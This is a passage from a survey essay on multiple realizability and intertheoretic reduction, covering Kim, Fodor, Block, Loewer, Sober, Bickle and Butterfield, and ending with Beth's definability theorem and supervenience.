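Some philosophers had responded to multiple realization by weakening the double arrow to a single one, so that P is enough for M but so are other states. Kim thought this gave up too much, because engineers who want to build a system with a certain psychology have to control both when it is in pain and when it is not. They therefore need a physical state that is present in that system whenever it is in pain and at no other time.

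With laws of this form, a physiologist can derive psychological laws for one structure at a time. Kim's example of a possible law is that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. Say that in humans pain goes with neural state P₁ and anxiety with P₂, and that neuroscientists discover that P₁ causes P₂. A human in pain is in P₁, which brings about P₂, and a human in P₂ is anxious. This is Nagel's derivation with "in humans" attached to every step. If the same psychological law is true of reptiles, there should be a parallel derivation that uses reptilian neural states. Kim called each of these a local reduction, and he suspected that local reductions are the rule in science generally. (Temperature, which is one thing in a gas and another in a solid, is the usual precedent.)

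Fodor had already allowed separate physical explanations of this sort for silver coins and shell beads. Kim thought that if anything counts as a reduction, these explanations do, and that Fodor missed this because he was considering only Nagel's uniform kind of reduction. So far, Fodor and Kim disagree largely about what the word "reduction" covers.

Antireductionists had a more serious objection, that realizers may vary within a single person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Block, who complained in 1978 that if psychologists narrowed their kinds enough to match neural kinds, they would lose most of their generalizations. Block and Fodor had cited brain damage as a cause of this variation. Ronald Endicott added in 1993 that a function can also come to depend on different structures during development or when the demands of a task change. The same year, Terence Horgan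 wrote that multiple realizability "might well begin at home", perhaps even in one person's nervous system at one moment, though he stressed that nobody knew whether it did.

Kim had anticipated such objections. He pointed out that neuroscientists look for mechanisms common to all or most normal members of a species, and that they probably have good reason to expect them. He also argued that the metaphysics would be the same even if they were wrong. However much people's brains differed, each person's psychology would still depend on, and reduce locally to, that person's own neurobiology. S would be a narrower structure, and one individual could have different structures at different times.

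This second argument defends physicalism better than it defends reduction. If S is the condition of one patient's brain between a stroke and recovery, the "law" covers one person for a few months. A psychologist has no use for it, and Kim admitted that research on such narrow structures might not be worth doing. He accepted that human psychology can be a science only because people happen to be physiologically alike.

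Horgan's possibility is harder to deal with, because narrowing the structure doesn't help. If one nervous system can realize the same belief in two ways at the same moment, both ways occur in the same S. Kim allowed that in such a case P could be a list, "P₁ or P₂". Local reduction would then depend on whether a list of alternatives can serve as a physical kind, which Fodor had denied.

### Jade and pain

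Putnam had refused to take lists of alternatives seriously, and Kim thought Putnam needed an argument for this. Kim asked why we shouldn't say that being in pain is being in Nₕ or Nᵣ or Nₘ, where these are the states that realize pain in humans, reptiles and imaginary Martians.

Many functionalists seem unable to avoid this. On the view David calls "hard-core functionalism" in *Kim's Functionalism* (1997), to be in pain is to be in some state with the right typical causes and effects. If Nₕ, Nᵣ and Nₘ are the only states that fit, then being in a state that fits is the same as being in one of those three, even if we call pain a higher-level property.

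Fodor answered that a list of unlike states is not a kind, because it does not appear in laws. Kim agreed that something is wrong with such lists, but he explained the problem in terms of projectibility. A generalization is projectible if finding Fs that are G gives us some reason to expect the next F to be G.

"Jade" covers two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Geologists might examine millions of pieces of jade, find every one green, and then discover that all of them were jadeite. They would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but no evidence about nephrite, and "Jade is green" would turn out to be two separate laws joined together.

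Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, illustrates the reasoning with a medical case. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis and failed nobody. Each of them also fits the description "has arthritis or lupus". If evidence about that wider group counted in the ordinary way, the 50,000 cases would confirm that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus. But that claim entails that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, and the records contain nothing about them.

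Not every "or" causes this trouble. Every emerald is either African or non-African, yet "emeralds are green" is a good law. African and non-African emeralds are alike in the relevant respects, and Kim's point is that jadeite and nephrite may not be alike in those respects.

Kim then argued that pain is like jade. Functionalists believe that a psychological regularity holds because of the physical mechanisms that realize it. If so, evidence that random sharp pains make humans anxious is evidence about the wiring of human brains, and gives us no reason to expect the same of Martians, whose wiring is different. Kim took it to be a law of nature that something is in pain exactly when it has one of pain's physical realizers. He concluded that pain and the property of having one of those realizers are either both scientific kinds or both not.

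- If both are kinds, a bridge law can link pain to the list, and Fodor's reason for rejecting such bridge laws is gone.
- If neither is a kind, there are no laws about pain as such. There is a science of human pain and perhaps one of reptilian pain, and each reduces locally.

The reductionist is right on either alternative. Kim's own reasoning favours the second, on which psychology, in his words, "remains scientific, though perhaps not a science". In *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, Millikan likewise writes that if psychological terms name multiply realized functional properties, then human, ape, Martian and robot psychology are different sciences.

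Kim also argued from causation. He held that the causal powers of a particular pain are those of the physical state that realizes it, and that denying this means believing in powers that emerge at the higher level and that nothing at the lower level accounts for. Scientists sort things into kinds by their causal powers, so if Nₕ and Nₘ have different powers, a human pain and a Martian pain belong to different kinds.

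People can still be in pain on this view, just as jade and tables exist though no scientist has a theory of either. On the second alternative, "pain" expresses a useful concept that applies to many unlike states, but no single property in nature corresponds to it. Block had asked what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them all pains. Kim replied that they share the pattern of causes and effects we use to apply the word, and that a functionalist can't offer anything more. He admitted that disjunctive kinds and the loss of pain as a general kind were "a troubling set of choices" and recommended neither.

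### Open and closed lists

Fodor answered Kim in 1997 in "Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years". As Block reports it, the argument depends on a distinction between closed and open disjunctions. Jade is a closed disjunction, because only jadeite and nephrite could be jade in any possible world. The realizers of pain form an open disjunction, because something made of silicon could be in pain even if nothing made of silicon ever has been. Fodor thought that Kim had overlooked this distinction.

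The distinction shows that pain isn't the same thing as any list of its actual realizers, since such a list would leave out the possible ones. But Kim's argument doesn't require a closed list, and he had said in 1992 that an open-ended one would not affect the metaphysics. He is worried about the evidence. If geologists can't project from jadeite to nephrite, which they can at least examine, psychologists are no better placed to project from human pain to realizers that nobody has yet imagined. Block concludes that the distinction strengthens Kim's argument, and it is hard to see how Fodor could avoid that result.

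Fodor had a better reply available. According to Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, he held that confirmation depends on the predicates we use and not only on what they apply to. Evidence could then support a generalization about pain without supporting the matching generalization about the list, although both cover the same cases. Block agrees that this is true of evidence in the ordinary sense, since a psychologist may not know that pain and the list coincide. Kim therefore needs a notion of support that doesn't depend on what anyone knows.

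But Fodor's defence can't rest on ignorance alone. A psychologist might know that pain and the list coincide, know how unlike the listed states are, and believe that laws about pain hold only because of those states. It would be odd if switching from one description to the other made her more confident about Martians.

A more promising way to resist Kim is to point to cases where evidence seems to carry over between unlike realizers, such as money. Someone who had only seen light silver coins drive out heavy ones would have been right to predict that rough beads would drive out polished ones in New Amsterdam, although silver and shell differ more than jadeite and nephrite do. Kim could answer that the traders were human in both cases, so the realizers were alike in the respect that mattered. That is probably right, but it also means that realizers can differ greatly in their chemistry and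 still be alike in the respect on which a law depends. Differences in material therefore don't settle whether a kind is projectible.

### Teacups, eyes and pilots' teeth

Block built his own reply on this possibility. His "Disney Principle" is that the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that satisfies a given description. Teacups think and talk in Disney films, but a real thinker needs more structure than a teacup has. Block guessed, for instance, that nothing wholly liquid or gaseous could think.

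Natural selection works within these limits. Eyes that evolved separately resemble one another because each has to bring light to a sensitive surface without losing the information it carries, and few materials are transparent enough to do this. If pain and thought are like eyes in this respect, their realizers are not completely heterogeneous.

How far we can project from one realizer to another then depends on what we are projecting. Block's best example is the psychologist Roger Shepard's result about generalization, such as reaching for a second piece of fruit because it resembles one you liked. The probability of generalizing falls roughly exponentially with distance in an abstract space of similarity, so if it halves over a certain distance, it halves again over the next equal distance. The pattern fits colour perception in pigeons and the perception of Morse code in people. Shepard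 also showed, on simple assumptions about an animal's needs and surroundings, that a good engineer would build this pattern into the animal. We can therefore expect it in the next species we test, and even in an intelligent machine.

Other regularities come from the particular way human brains are built. Some pilots of unpressurized planes in the Second World War felt pain in their teeth as their sinuses expanded, and air force dentists traced it to earlier dental work done without a local anaesthetic. People who have lost a hand may feel it being touched when someone touches their cheek, because the areas of the cortex that receive signals from the hand and the cheek are next to each other. We have little reason to expect either effect in a creature that evolved separately.

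Block concluded that kinds are relative and come in degrees. Perception is a kind with respect to properties like Shepard's curve, and much less of one with respect to properties like phantom touch. The list of physical states that realize perception is also more of a kind with respect to some properties than others. Kim's dilemma relies on the assumption that something either is or isn't a kind, but usually it is one to some extent.

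This account handles jade well, and it explains why biologists reasonably project from one species to another and why those projections are sometimes wrong. Block suggests that even if a million green samples are all jadeite, they give us some slight reason to expect nephrite to be green, since there can't be very many ways of making a stone that looks like jade.

His reply has problems, though. If reduction depends on what is a kind and kinds come in degrees, there is no fact of the matter about whether psychology reduces, which neither Kim nor Fodor would welcome. Nobody knows how tight the constraints on minds are, and Block also warned that evolutionary guesses about them are easy to make but unreliable. Pain that seizes our attention seems useful, for example, but it would hinder someone with a sprained ankle who has to escape from a bear. Shepard's law is a poor model for most of experimental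 psychology because, as Shepard stressed, one could work it out largely by thought.

Kim's causal argument also still stands. Pens don't dissolve in their own ink, and we can expect the same of the next pen, but that hardly makes being a pen a cause of anything. Block suggested separating the kinds that support predictions from the kinds that have causal powers. A psychologist who wants to say that pain as such makes people wince needs more than a kind that supports predictions.

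### Clusters as kinds

Another reply accepts that pain and the list of its physical realizers are both kinds but denies that this helps the reductionist. Molina Marchese (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and Disjunction for the Special Sciences*, develops this view using the homeostatic property cluster, an idea from the philosophy of biology. Members of a species share a group of properties that recur together reliably enough for biologists to generalize about them, although no single property is essential and any one member may lack some. Molina Marchese proposes that the varied brain states behind a memory or a desire form clusters of this sort, which are stable enough to appear in explanations even though they vary between occasions and between animals.

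But the properties in a cluster occur together, whereas the alternatives in a list joined by "or" need never do so. Human hunger and mollusc hunger might each involve a stable cluster with nothing connecting the two, and a local reductionist would then identify each kind of hunger with its own cluster. Molina Marchese replies that biological clusters also have features that evolution has spread across species. That may be enough for animals with common ancestors, but not for Martians or machines. The argument is also partly circular. It counts disjunctive properties as natural kinds because they are clusters, and it counts clusters as natural kinds by assuming that disjunctive properties are natural kinds.

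If the proposal succeeded, Kim's first alternative would apply, and a reductionist could put the cluster into a bridge law. Molina Marchese also foresees this "backdoor strategy" and replies that brains have a developmental and evolutionary history, which purely physical, law-based explanations don't capture. A reductionist will ask why physics can't describe that history too.

### Why there is anything except physics

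Fodor ended his 1997 paper by asking why there is anything except physics, a question that none of these proposals answers. The special sciences contain reliable regularities, and the mechanisms behind any one of them typically differ greatly from one another. Fodor asked how "unimaginably complicated to-ings and fro-ings" of particles converge on the same simple pattern, and admitted, "I don't even know how to think about why."

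Loewer traces the puzzle to three beliefs. The first is that everything the special sciences describe is composed of or realized by microphysical entities. The second is that the laws of microphysics are complete, so they determine how any physical state develops, or at least the chances of each outcome. The third is that the special sciences have their own kinds and laws, which do not reduce to those of physics. Fodor held all three, while Kim rejected the third.

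On a modest reading of the third belief, the special sciences have their own concepts, evidence and methods, and their laws describe patterns that physics generates. On a stronger reading, their laws are additional facts that the physical facts do not determine. Loewer attributes the stronger reading to Fodor and recalls a story Fodor liked to tell, in which God gives the angels a list of psychological laws and tells them to make the laws hold. When the angels ask what physics he would like, God replies that he doesn't care, so long as it implements the list.

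To test the stronger reading, Loewer imagines two worlds with the same physical facts and the same laws of physics. Gresham's law is a basic law in only one of them. Every economic event has a physical realization, so in both worlds the same Germans hoard the same gold coins in the 1920s after the same paper money appears. The pattern holds in both worlds under every condition that physics permits.

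In both worlds, the gold would also have stayed in circulation if the government had not issued the paper money. An economist who believes in irreducible laws and one who doesn't would make the same predictions with the same success. According to Loewer, the extra law might at most make it true that Gresham's law would still have held if the fundamental physics had been Newtonian, and no experiment could check that.

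So irreducible laws, in the stronger sense, would be redundant. The argument assumes that physics is complete, and that if people had bad money, the same things would happen as if one of its physical realizers occurred. Fodor could reject the second assumption, because he held that claims about what would happen if people had bad money need a law in the vocabulary of economics. But if bad money can't occur without one of its realizers, or any of them without bad money, it is hard to see how the choice of description could change what would follow.

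Loewer takes more seriously an example that he quotes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. In the early eighteenth century John Arbuthnot found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of the previous 82 years. In principle a physicist could trace every conception, predict the sex of each child and add up the totals, but the 82-year run would still look like a gigantic coincidence. Given R. A. Fisher's later explanation, which appeals to natural selection, it no longer looks like one.

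Loewer agrees that the physicist's story leaves something out, but he doesn't think an additional law of biology could supply it. If the pattern follows from physics, the law doesn't make it less of a coincidence, and if the pattern doesn't follow, physics is not complete.

He concludes that the answer to Fodor's question must lie within physics. The fundamental laws, together with the actual arrangement of matter, must entail the regularities of the special sciences. The 2009 paper argues that an account of this entailment must exist but does not give one. It cites the history of thermodynamics and statistical physics as a start and leaves the details to companion papers. Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker later proposed a more direct answer, that different realizers obey the same law because they share a physical property.

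Loewer agrees with Fodor that reduction by bridge laws between kinds fails. His conclusion does not require such reduction, because physics could entail that bad money drives out good without having any kind that corresponds to money.

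## Replies that change what reduction requires, 1975 to 2013

Loewer's conclusion does not require the kinds of economics to match the kinds of physics, but Fodor had made that match part of what reduction means. From the mid-1970s, several philosophers questioned Fodor's requirement without disputing that pain has varied realizers. They asked what relation between two theories a reduction needs.

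### Bridge laws that run one way

In 1979 Robert Richardson argued that Fodor had misunderstood Nagel. Nagel's detailed examples use two-way bridge laws, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richardson held that Nagel's derivations need only one-way laws, which state that a physical condition is enough for a higher-level one.

The ideal gas shows how this can work. Nagel's derivation began with PV = (2/3)NE, which comes from mechanics alone. The bridge law needs to run only from the mechanical side to the thermal side: if a gas has mean kinetic energy E, its temperature T is 2E/3k. Every gas has some mean kinetic energy, so every gas has the temperature that this law assigns to it. Substituting (3/2)kT for E gives PV = NkT. The derivation does not require everything at temperature T to have that mean kinetic energy, so a block of iron can be equally hot for a different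 reason.

The same pattern applies to a law of psychology, say that hungry animals look for food. Suppose that hunger goes with state A₁ in mammals and A₂ in octopuses, and that the search for food goes with B₁ and B₂. We then have:

- one-way bridge laws: whatever is in A₁ or in A₂ is hungry, and whatever is in B₁ or in B₂ is looking for food;
- laws of physiology: A₁ brings about B₁, and A₂ brings about B₂.

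A mammal in A₁ is hungry, goes into B₁, and so looks for food. An octopus in A₂ does the same by way of B₂. We have explained the regularity in both animals without finding any state they share.

But these premises don't yet entail the general law, because a third creature could be hungry without being in A₁ or A₂, and it might not look for food. To derive the law, we have to add that every hungry creature is in A₁ or A₂. The gas derivation needed a similar premise, but it was trivial there because every gas has some mean kinetic energy. This explains Nagel's warning that one-way bridge laws are not always enough.

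Richardson's point doesn't rescue type identity. Identity runs both ways, so if hunger is A₁, an octopus that is never in A₁ is never hungry. The one-way law is compatible with hunger being a functional state, or even a non-physical state that always accompanies A₁. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, too, the reply leaves the argument against the identity theory standing. Together with the missing premise, the one-way laws entail that a creature is hungry if and only if it is in A₁ or A₂, the kind of list Fodor refused to accept as a bridge law. The remaining question is whether a derivation that uses such a list can count as a reduction.

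### Derivations that contain "or"

Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, sets out the disputed derivation for a higher-level law "if P then Q":

1. If A₁ then B₁, if A₂ then B₂, and so on up to Aₙ and Bₙ.
2. So if A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ, then B₁ or B₂ or … or Bₙ.
3. Something has P if and only if it has A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ.
4. Something has Q if and only if it has B₁ or B₂ or … or Bₙ.
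5. So if P then Q.

Fodor denied that lines 2 to 4 are laws, so he also denied that the derivation explains why the conclusion is a law. Sober replied that if the premises hold by natural necessity, so does the conclusion. He found it hard to believe that the law stays mysterious merely because its derivation is "peppered with the word 'or'".

Sober also doubts that laws must exclude lists of alternatives. At a certain pressure, water boils if it is hotter than 100°C, which covers 101°C, 102°C and so on. A defender of Fodor can answer that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, while the realizers of hunger may work quite differently. Sober accepts the difference but doesn't see why it should keep the list out of a law. Fodor had warned that anyone who allows these disjunctive laws needs a new account of what a kind is. Sober compares this warning to Pascal's wager because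 it gives us a motive for rejecting such laws but no evidence against them.

Another objection is that the lists in lines 3 and 4 could never be complete. Sober answers that this objection no longer rests on multiple realization alone, and that if we don't know all the realizers yet, reduction may still be possible in principle. His answer is inadequate for an infinite list, because nobody could write down a premise containing one.

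Putnam also complained that low-level derivations explain badly. His example, from 1975, was a cubical peg with 15/16-inch sides. It goes through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across, because the diagonal of its face is about 1.33 inches. Putnam thought that the sizes and shapes explain this, and that an account of every particle in the peg and the board would bury the explanation in irrelevant detail. Sober thinks that an explanation with more detail than we want is still an explanation. By contrast, it would be a mistake to say that the peg went through because it was green, since the colour had no effect. The choice between a general explanation and a detailed one depends on what we want to know.

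The details matter more when laws are probabilistic. Suppose that cigarettes contain one of two carcinogens, that the first gives a smoker a 20% chance of lung cancer and the second a 5% chance, and that half of all smokers get each. (The numbers are only for illustration.) The higher-level law then says that smokers have a 12.5% chance of cancer:

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%

If manufacturers change their tobacco so that 80% of smokers get the first carcinogen, the figure rises to 17%. A chemist can explain why the old figure held and why it changed, but only if she knows how common each carcinogen is as well as what each one does. The laws of the lower-level science alone therefore don't yield the higher-level law. Sober doubts that a figure that depends on the mix expresses a law, if laws must hold at all times.

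His most interesting argument uses multiple realization as a premise for reductionism. When philosophers say that A₁ realizes P, they mean in part that anything with A₁ must also have P. So if every higher-level property has physical realizers, a system's complete physical state, X, fixes all its higher-level properties at that time, M. Let B be any later event. By the rules of probability,

Pr(B | X) = Pr(B | X and M) × Pr(M | X) + Pr(B and not-M | X)

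If X fixes M, then Pr(M | X) is 1 and the last term is 0, which leaves

Pr(B | X) = Pr(B | X and M)

If we knew a person's complete physical state, learning what the person believes or feels would not improve our predictions. Physical details can, however, improve a prediction based on a higher-level fact. For example, if we know that someone smokes, learning which carcinogen is in the smoke can help us predict whether they will get cancer. Sober calls this asymmetry "reductionism of a sort".

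This is a modest sort of physicalism, because a dualist who thinks that strict laws tie every sensation to a brain state also holds that X fixes M, and so gets the same equation. Sober argues only that people who appeal to multiple realization usually assume that the physical facts fix all the others. He does not argue for the assumption itself.

### Temperature

In the 1980s, the reductionists Berent Enç, Clifford Hooker and Patricia Churchland pointed out that a famous reduction, that of temperature, already allowed for varied realizers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. In a solid, where molecules can only vibrate around fixed positions, it is their mean maximal kinetic energy. In a plasma, where the molecules have broken apart, it is something different. Even empty space can have a temperature, that of the radiation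 passing through it.

Physicists regard temperature as a model of successful reduction, yet no single formula links it to energy in both a gas and radiation. At 300 kelvin and atmospheric pressure, the molecules in a cubic metre of helium have about 150,000 joules of kinetic energy, while a cubic metre of empty space at the same temperature contains about six millionths of a joule of radiation. Doubling the temperature doubles the energy of a fixed amount of helium but increases the energy of the radiation in a fixed volume sixteenfold.

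In 1998 John Bickle took the temperature example further. A gas can have the same temperature with its molecules in indefinitely many different arrangements, and each collision produces a new one. A molecule in ordinary air collides several billion times a second, so the realizer of temperature changes constantly within a single gas. Horgan thought this sort of variation might occur within one person's brain, and antireductionists considered it the most damaging to reduction.

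An antireductionist can reply that these arrangements share an obvious physical property, since the mean kinetic energy is the same in all of them. Physicists also have a property that covers gases, solids, plasmas and radiation. Let S be the entropy of a system, which is Boltzmann's constant k times the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements open to it, and let U be its total energy. Then, with volume and particle number held fixed,

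1/T = ∂S/∂U

A system is hot if a little extra energy makes relatively few new arrangements possible. For a gas of N single atoms with energy U, the number of arrangements is proportional to U to the power 3N/2. The entropy S is therefore (3/2)Nk ln U plus terms that don't depend on U, and its rate of change with U is (3/2)Nk/U. Temperature is defined by setting this rate equal to 1/T, which gives U = (3/2)NkT. The mean energy per atom is then (3/2)kT, which is Nagel's bridge law. The same definition yields the fourth-power rule for radiation.

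Temperature is therefore a counterexample to any argument that infers irreducibility directly from varied realizers. It helps less with reducing pain, because nobody knows of a physical quantity that is to pain what ∂S/∂U is to temperature. Paul Churchland suggested in 1982 that cognition might have a common basis below neurobiology and biochemistry, in the thermodynamics of systems far from equilibrium. He was encouraged by parallels between learning and other biological processes, but such parallels fall far short of a definition.

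### Images, tokens and sets of models

Nagel's account also had a difficulty unrelated to minds. According to Galileo's law, a body falling near the earth has constant acceleration. Newton's theory of gravitation implies that the acceleration increases slightly as the body falls, by about 0.003 per cent over 100 metres. Strictly speaking, the two are inconsistent, so Newton's theory can't entail Galileo's law, yet this looks like a clear case of reduction. Nagel was willing to count the derivation of a close approximation as a reduction.

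Bickle (2012), in *Structuralist Contributions*, describes two revised accounts of reduction. In 1967 Kenneth Schaffner proposed that scientists deduce a corrected version of the old theory, still using bridge laws, which connect the two theories' vocabularies. In 1981 Hooker proposed that they instead deduce an "image" of the old theory, a counterpart that is built entirely in the new theory's vocabulary and has the same explanatory power. This deduction contains no bridge laws, so critics can't object that its bridge laws would have to be disjunctive. The image must still resemble the old theory closely enough.

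The account also allows different reductions to have different consequences for the old theory's kinds. We can keep them if the theory needs almost no correction, as physicists kept visible light when they identified it with electromagnetic radiation, and we may drop them if it needs a great deal, as chemists dropped phlogiston. Pain could in principle be kept or dropped. The account's weak point is the resemblance, which neither Schaffner nor Hooker managed to define. Hooker admitted that this part of his account was "very programmatic".

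Hooker dealt with multiple realization separately, through what he called token-to-token reduction. Suppose that a functional theory describes what an adding machine does, and that we choose a class of systems, such as electronic calculators, on independent grounds. Members of the class that satisfy the functional theory reduce token to token if each is identical with some device of an appropriate electronic type. Mechanical adding machines belong to another class, and their reduction requires another type of device.

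Identifying particular systems with particular systems, as Hooker does, differs little by itself from token physicalism, which Fodor accepted and did not regard as reduction. Hooker's claim to have described a reduction therefore depends on the other half of his account, in which we deduce an image of the functional theory from the theory of the mechanism.

Bickle tried to make the whole account exact by treating a theory as a set of models, meaning structures that satisfy the theory's laws. Nagel had treated a theory as a set of sentences. One model in thermodynamics is a gas with a certain pressure, volume and temperature. A model in the kinetic theory specifies the position and velocity of every molecule. A reduction is then a relation that pairs models of the reducing theory with models of the reduced theory, under conditions that take the place of Nagel's connectability and derivability.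 The relation can pair a huge number of molecular models with one thermodynamic model, so multiple realization is just a many-one relation. Colin Klein defended a similar approach in 2013.

Such a relation can hold between theories when neither reduces to the other, as Schaffner had observed of the theories of heat and fluid flow, which share a formal structure. C. U. Moulines therefore required links between the things the theories are about, such as a link from genes to sequences of organic molecules. This requirement excludes Schaffner's example but leaves open whether neuroscience and psychology are related in the required way. Bickle himself came to doubt that reduction should be studied through relations between theories. In his 2012 paper he argues that neuroscientists who call their work reductionist mostly intervene in molecular mechanisms and track the effects on behaviour.

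### Reduction by definition

Other philosophers kept Nagel's derivations and became more liberal about what could go into them. Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, uses the logicians' notion of a definitional extension. Take a basic theory, and add one definition for each term that belongs only to the higher-level theory. If every theorem of the higher-level theory then follows, the higher-level theory is a definitional extension of the basic one. For a mental predicate M, the definition has the form

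∀x (M(x) ↔ φ(x))

where φ is a formula that contains only the vocabulary of the basic theory. The formula may be as long as we like, provided it is finite.

Many philosophers had assumed that functional kinds don't fit this pattern. Butterfield points out that they do, if the formula can refer to properties in general. On his version, an animal is in pain if and only if it has some physical property that damage to its tissues typically causes and that typically causes aversive behaviour. In symbols, with R ranging over physical properties, D(R) for "tissue damage typically causes R" and V(R) for "R typically causes aversive behaviour",

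Pain(x) ↔ ∃R (D(R) ∧ V(R) ∧ R(x))

This one definition covers mammals, octopuses and Martians, and we can state it without knowing any of the realizers. It quantifies over properties, so it goes beyond first-order logic, but logicians can treat properties as a further sort of object and use set theory to reason about them.

The definition belongs to a physical theory only if that theory can also express "tissue damage", "aversive behaviour" and "typically causes". Aversive behaviour includes wincing, swimming away and, in Putnam's preferred cases, whatever an extraterrestrial does, so it seems to vary as much as pain does. Butterfield expects that one would often need a succession of functional definitions, each for a different level. Patricia Churchland similarly suggested in 1986 that scientists also construct functional theories at levels between the physiology of single neurons and cognitive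 psychology. Whether such a chain of definitions or theories reaches physics is an empirical question.

Some philosophers want more from reduction than definitions that let one theory be deduced from another. Nagel added informally that the defining formula must play a role in the reducing theory, which would exclude a mixed list of realizers. Kim complained that Nagel's bridge laws are "brute unexplained primitives" and proposed replacing them with functional definitions. Butterfield sees no need to choose, because a functional definition can serve as a bridge law. He thinks that whether to reserve the word "reduction" for something stricter is partly a matter of words, and that the achievement lies in the deduction.

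### Determination without reduction

In 1975 Geoffrey Hellman and Frank Thompson looked for a physicalism that required no definitions. One of its principles, as quoted in *Ontological Physicalism and Property Pluralism* (2000), was that "everything concrete is exhausted by basic physical objects". Another was that the physical facts determine all the others. They held that both could be true even if psychology did not reduce to physics.

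Determination here is supervenience, and a simple version of it is close to definition. Suppose that no two animals differ mentally without differing physically. We can then join complete physical descriptions of all the animals in pain with "or", as with the monetary exchanges. The list applies only to animals in pain, because any animal that satisfies it is physically exactly like one in pain and so is in pain too. If the list is finite, it defines pain, but if it is infinite we have only an infinitely long "definition", which is why philosophers have sometimes called supervenience "infinitary reduction".

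Butterfield sets out two defects in the simple version. First, some properties depend on a thing's surroundings, as in the case of the actor's dollar bill. Second, if we consider only actual objects, there may be no two that match exactly, and then it would be trivially true that no physically matching objects differ mentally. The usual remedy for both is to compare whole possible worlds. Supervenience then becomes the claim that any two worlds that are alike physically are alike mentally.

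Many philosophers in the 1970s and 1980s thought that mental facts depended on physical facts but that psychology could not be reduced to physics, because the list of physical realizers for a mental kind would be infinite. This view assumes that an infinite list has no finite equivalent, which is often false. Infinitely many arrangements of molecules realize a temperature of 300 kelvin in a gas, but the short description "the mean kinetic energy is 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules" covers all of them.

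### Beth's theorem

The logician Evert Beth proved in 1953 that under certain conditions there must be a finite equivalent. Let 𝓑 be a set of basic predicates and M one further predicate. An interpretation specifies a collection of objects and settles which of them each predicate applies to. For a class α of interpretations, there are two ways in which 𝓑 might fix M:

- **Implicit definability.** For all I and J in α with the same objects, if I and J agree on every predicate in 𝓑, then they agree on M.
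- **Explicit definability.** There is a formula φ(x), containing only predicates in 𝓑, such that ∀x (M(x) ↔ φ(x)) is true in every interpretation in α.

Implicit definability is supervenience with interpretations in place of possible worlds. Explicit definability easily implies implicit definability. Beth's theorem is the converse for first-order theories, whose sentences are finite and generalize about objects but not properties. If α consists of all the models of some first-order theory, and 𝓑 implicitly defines M over α, then 𝓑 explicitly defines M over α.

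A queue provides a small example. The basic predicate is A(x, y), "x is ahead of y", and the further predicate is M(x), "x is being served". The theory has three axioms:

1. If x is ahead of y, then y is not ahead of x.
2. Somebody is being served.
3. Whoever is being served is ahead of everybody else.

None of these is a definition of "being served". But suppose that two interpretations agree on who is ahead of whom, and that Ann is being served in one and Bob in the other. By the third axiom Ann is ahead of Bob and Bob is ahead of Ann, which the first axiom forbids. So the order of the queue fixes who is being served, and by Beth's theorem there must be an explicit definition. Here it is easy to find:

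∀x (M(x) ↔ ∀y (y = x ∨ A(x, y)))

Somebody is being served if and only if they are ahead of everybody else.

The general proof starts the same way, with a second copy of the theory in which a new predicate M′ replaces M and the basic predicates stay the same. Implicit definability means that the two copies together entail M(x) → M′(x). A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so we can rearrange this entailment. The axioms used from the first copy, together with M(x), entail that if the axioms used from the second copy hold, then M′(x). The two sides can share only the basic predicates, so Craig's interpolation lemma guarantees a formula φ(x) in those predicates that follows from the first side and entails the second. Given the axioms, M(x) therefore entails φ(x), and φ(x) entails M′(x). Changing M′ back to M in the second entailment gives M(x) ↔ φ(x).

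Beth's theorem puts no limit on the length of the definition φ, so someone who finds it obvious that pain has no physical definition may only be noticing that it has no short one. Butterfield complains that philosophers have neglected the theorem, although Hellman and Thompson drew attention to it in 1975. A philosopher who wants supervenience without reduction can accept the finite definition and require more of reduction, for instance that φ name a physical kind, which is in effect Fodor's position. Hellman and Thompson instead denied that Beth's conditions hold for science.

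They reason from arithmetic, where any first-order theory of the whole numbers has unintended models, which contain extra objects beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. A scientist who counts atoms means the ordinary numbers, so the situations that scientists treat as possible are only some of the models of their theories. Over this narrower class, supervenience need not imply definability.

Truth in arithmetic is a proven example of supervenience without definability. Give each sentence of arithmetic a code number, and let "True" apply to the code numbers of the true sentences. The ordinary numbers, with addition and multiplication, determine which sentences are true, so "True" supervenes on arithmetic. But Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic applies to exactly those code numbers. If one did, we could construct a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true. This is consistent with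 Beth's theorem, which concerns all the models of a theory, because some of those models agree on the arithmetic and disagree about "True".

Hellman and Thompson's example of arithmetical truth shows that supervenience without definability is possible. Whether pain is a similar case is still untested, because nobody has a theory of pain precise enough to test.

### Supervenience in one world

Beth's conditions also fail, for a simpler reason, if we consider only the actual world. Gyenis does this when he defines his relation between theories by comparing regions of actual space and time. In Beth's terms, the actual world is one interpretation. If α contains only that interpretation, there are no others to compare it with, so any set of predicates implicitly defines any predicate and the condition is trivially met. A claim about the actual world has content only if it compares objects within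 that interpretation, which Beth's theorem does not do.

Suppose the world contains just one queue, and the person being served happens to be the only one wearing a hat. In this world, being served supervenes on wearing a hat, because no two people in the queue differ in whether they are being served without differing in whether they wear a hat. "Wears a hat" also picks out exactly the person being served. But no law explains this connection, and a second queue would probably break it.

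When the number of cases is finite, supervenience in one world always yields at least a definition that happens to hold in that world, since we can list the basic descriptions of the cases that fall under the higher-level predicate. When the number is infinite, even that kind of definition may not exist. Suppose that physics distinguishes infinitely many regions. Any way of sorting them into groups supervenes on physics, provided that regions physics doesn't distinguish stay together. Georg Cantor's argument that there are more sets of whole numbers than whole numbers also shows that there are more such sortings than whole numbers. But a language with a finite vocabulary has only as many finite formulas as there are whole numbers. Most of these sortings therefore have no finite definition in physics, however long.

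## Whether mental kinds are in fact multiply realized: the evidence since 1999

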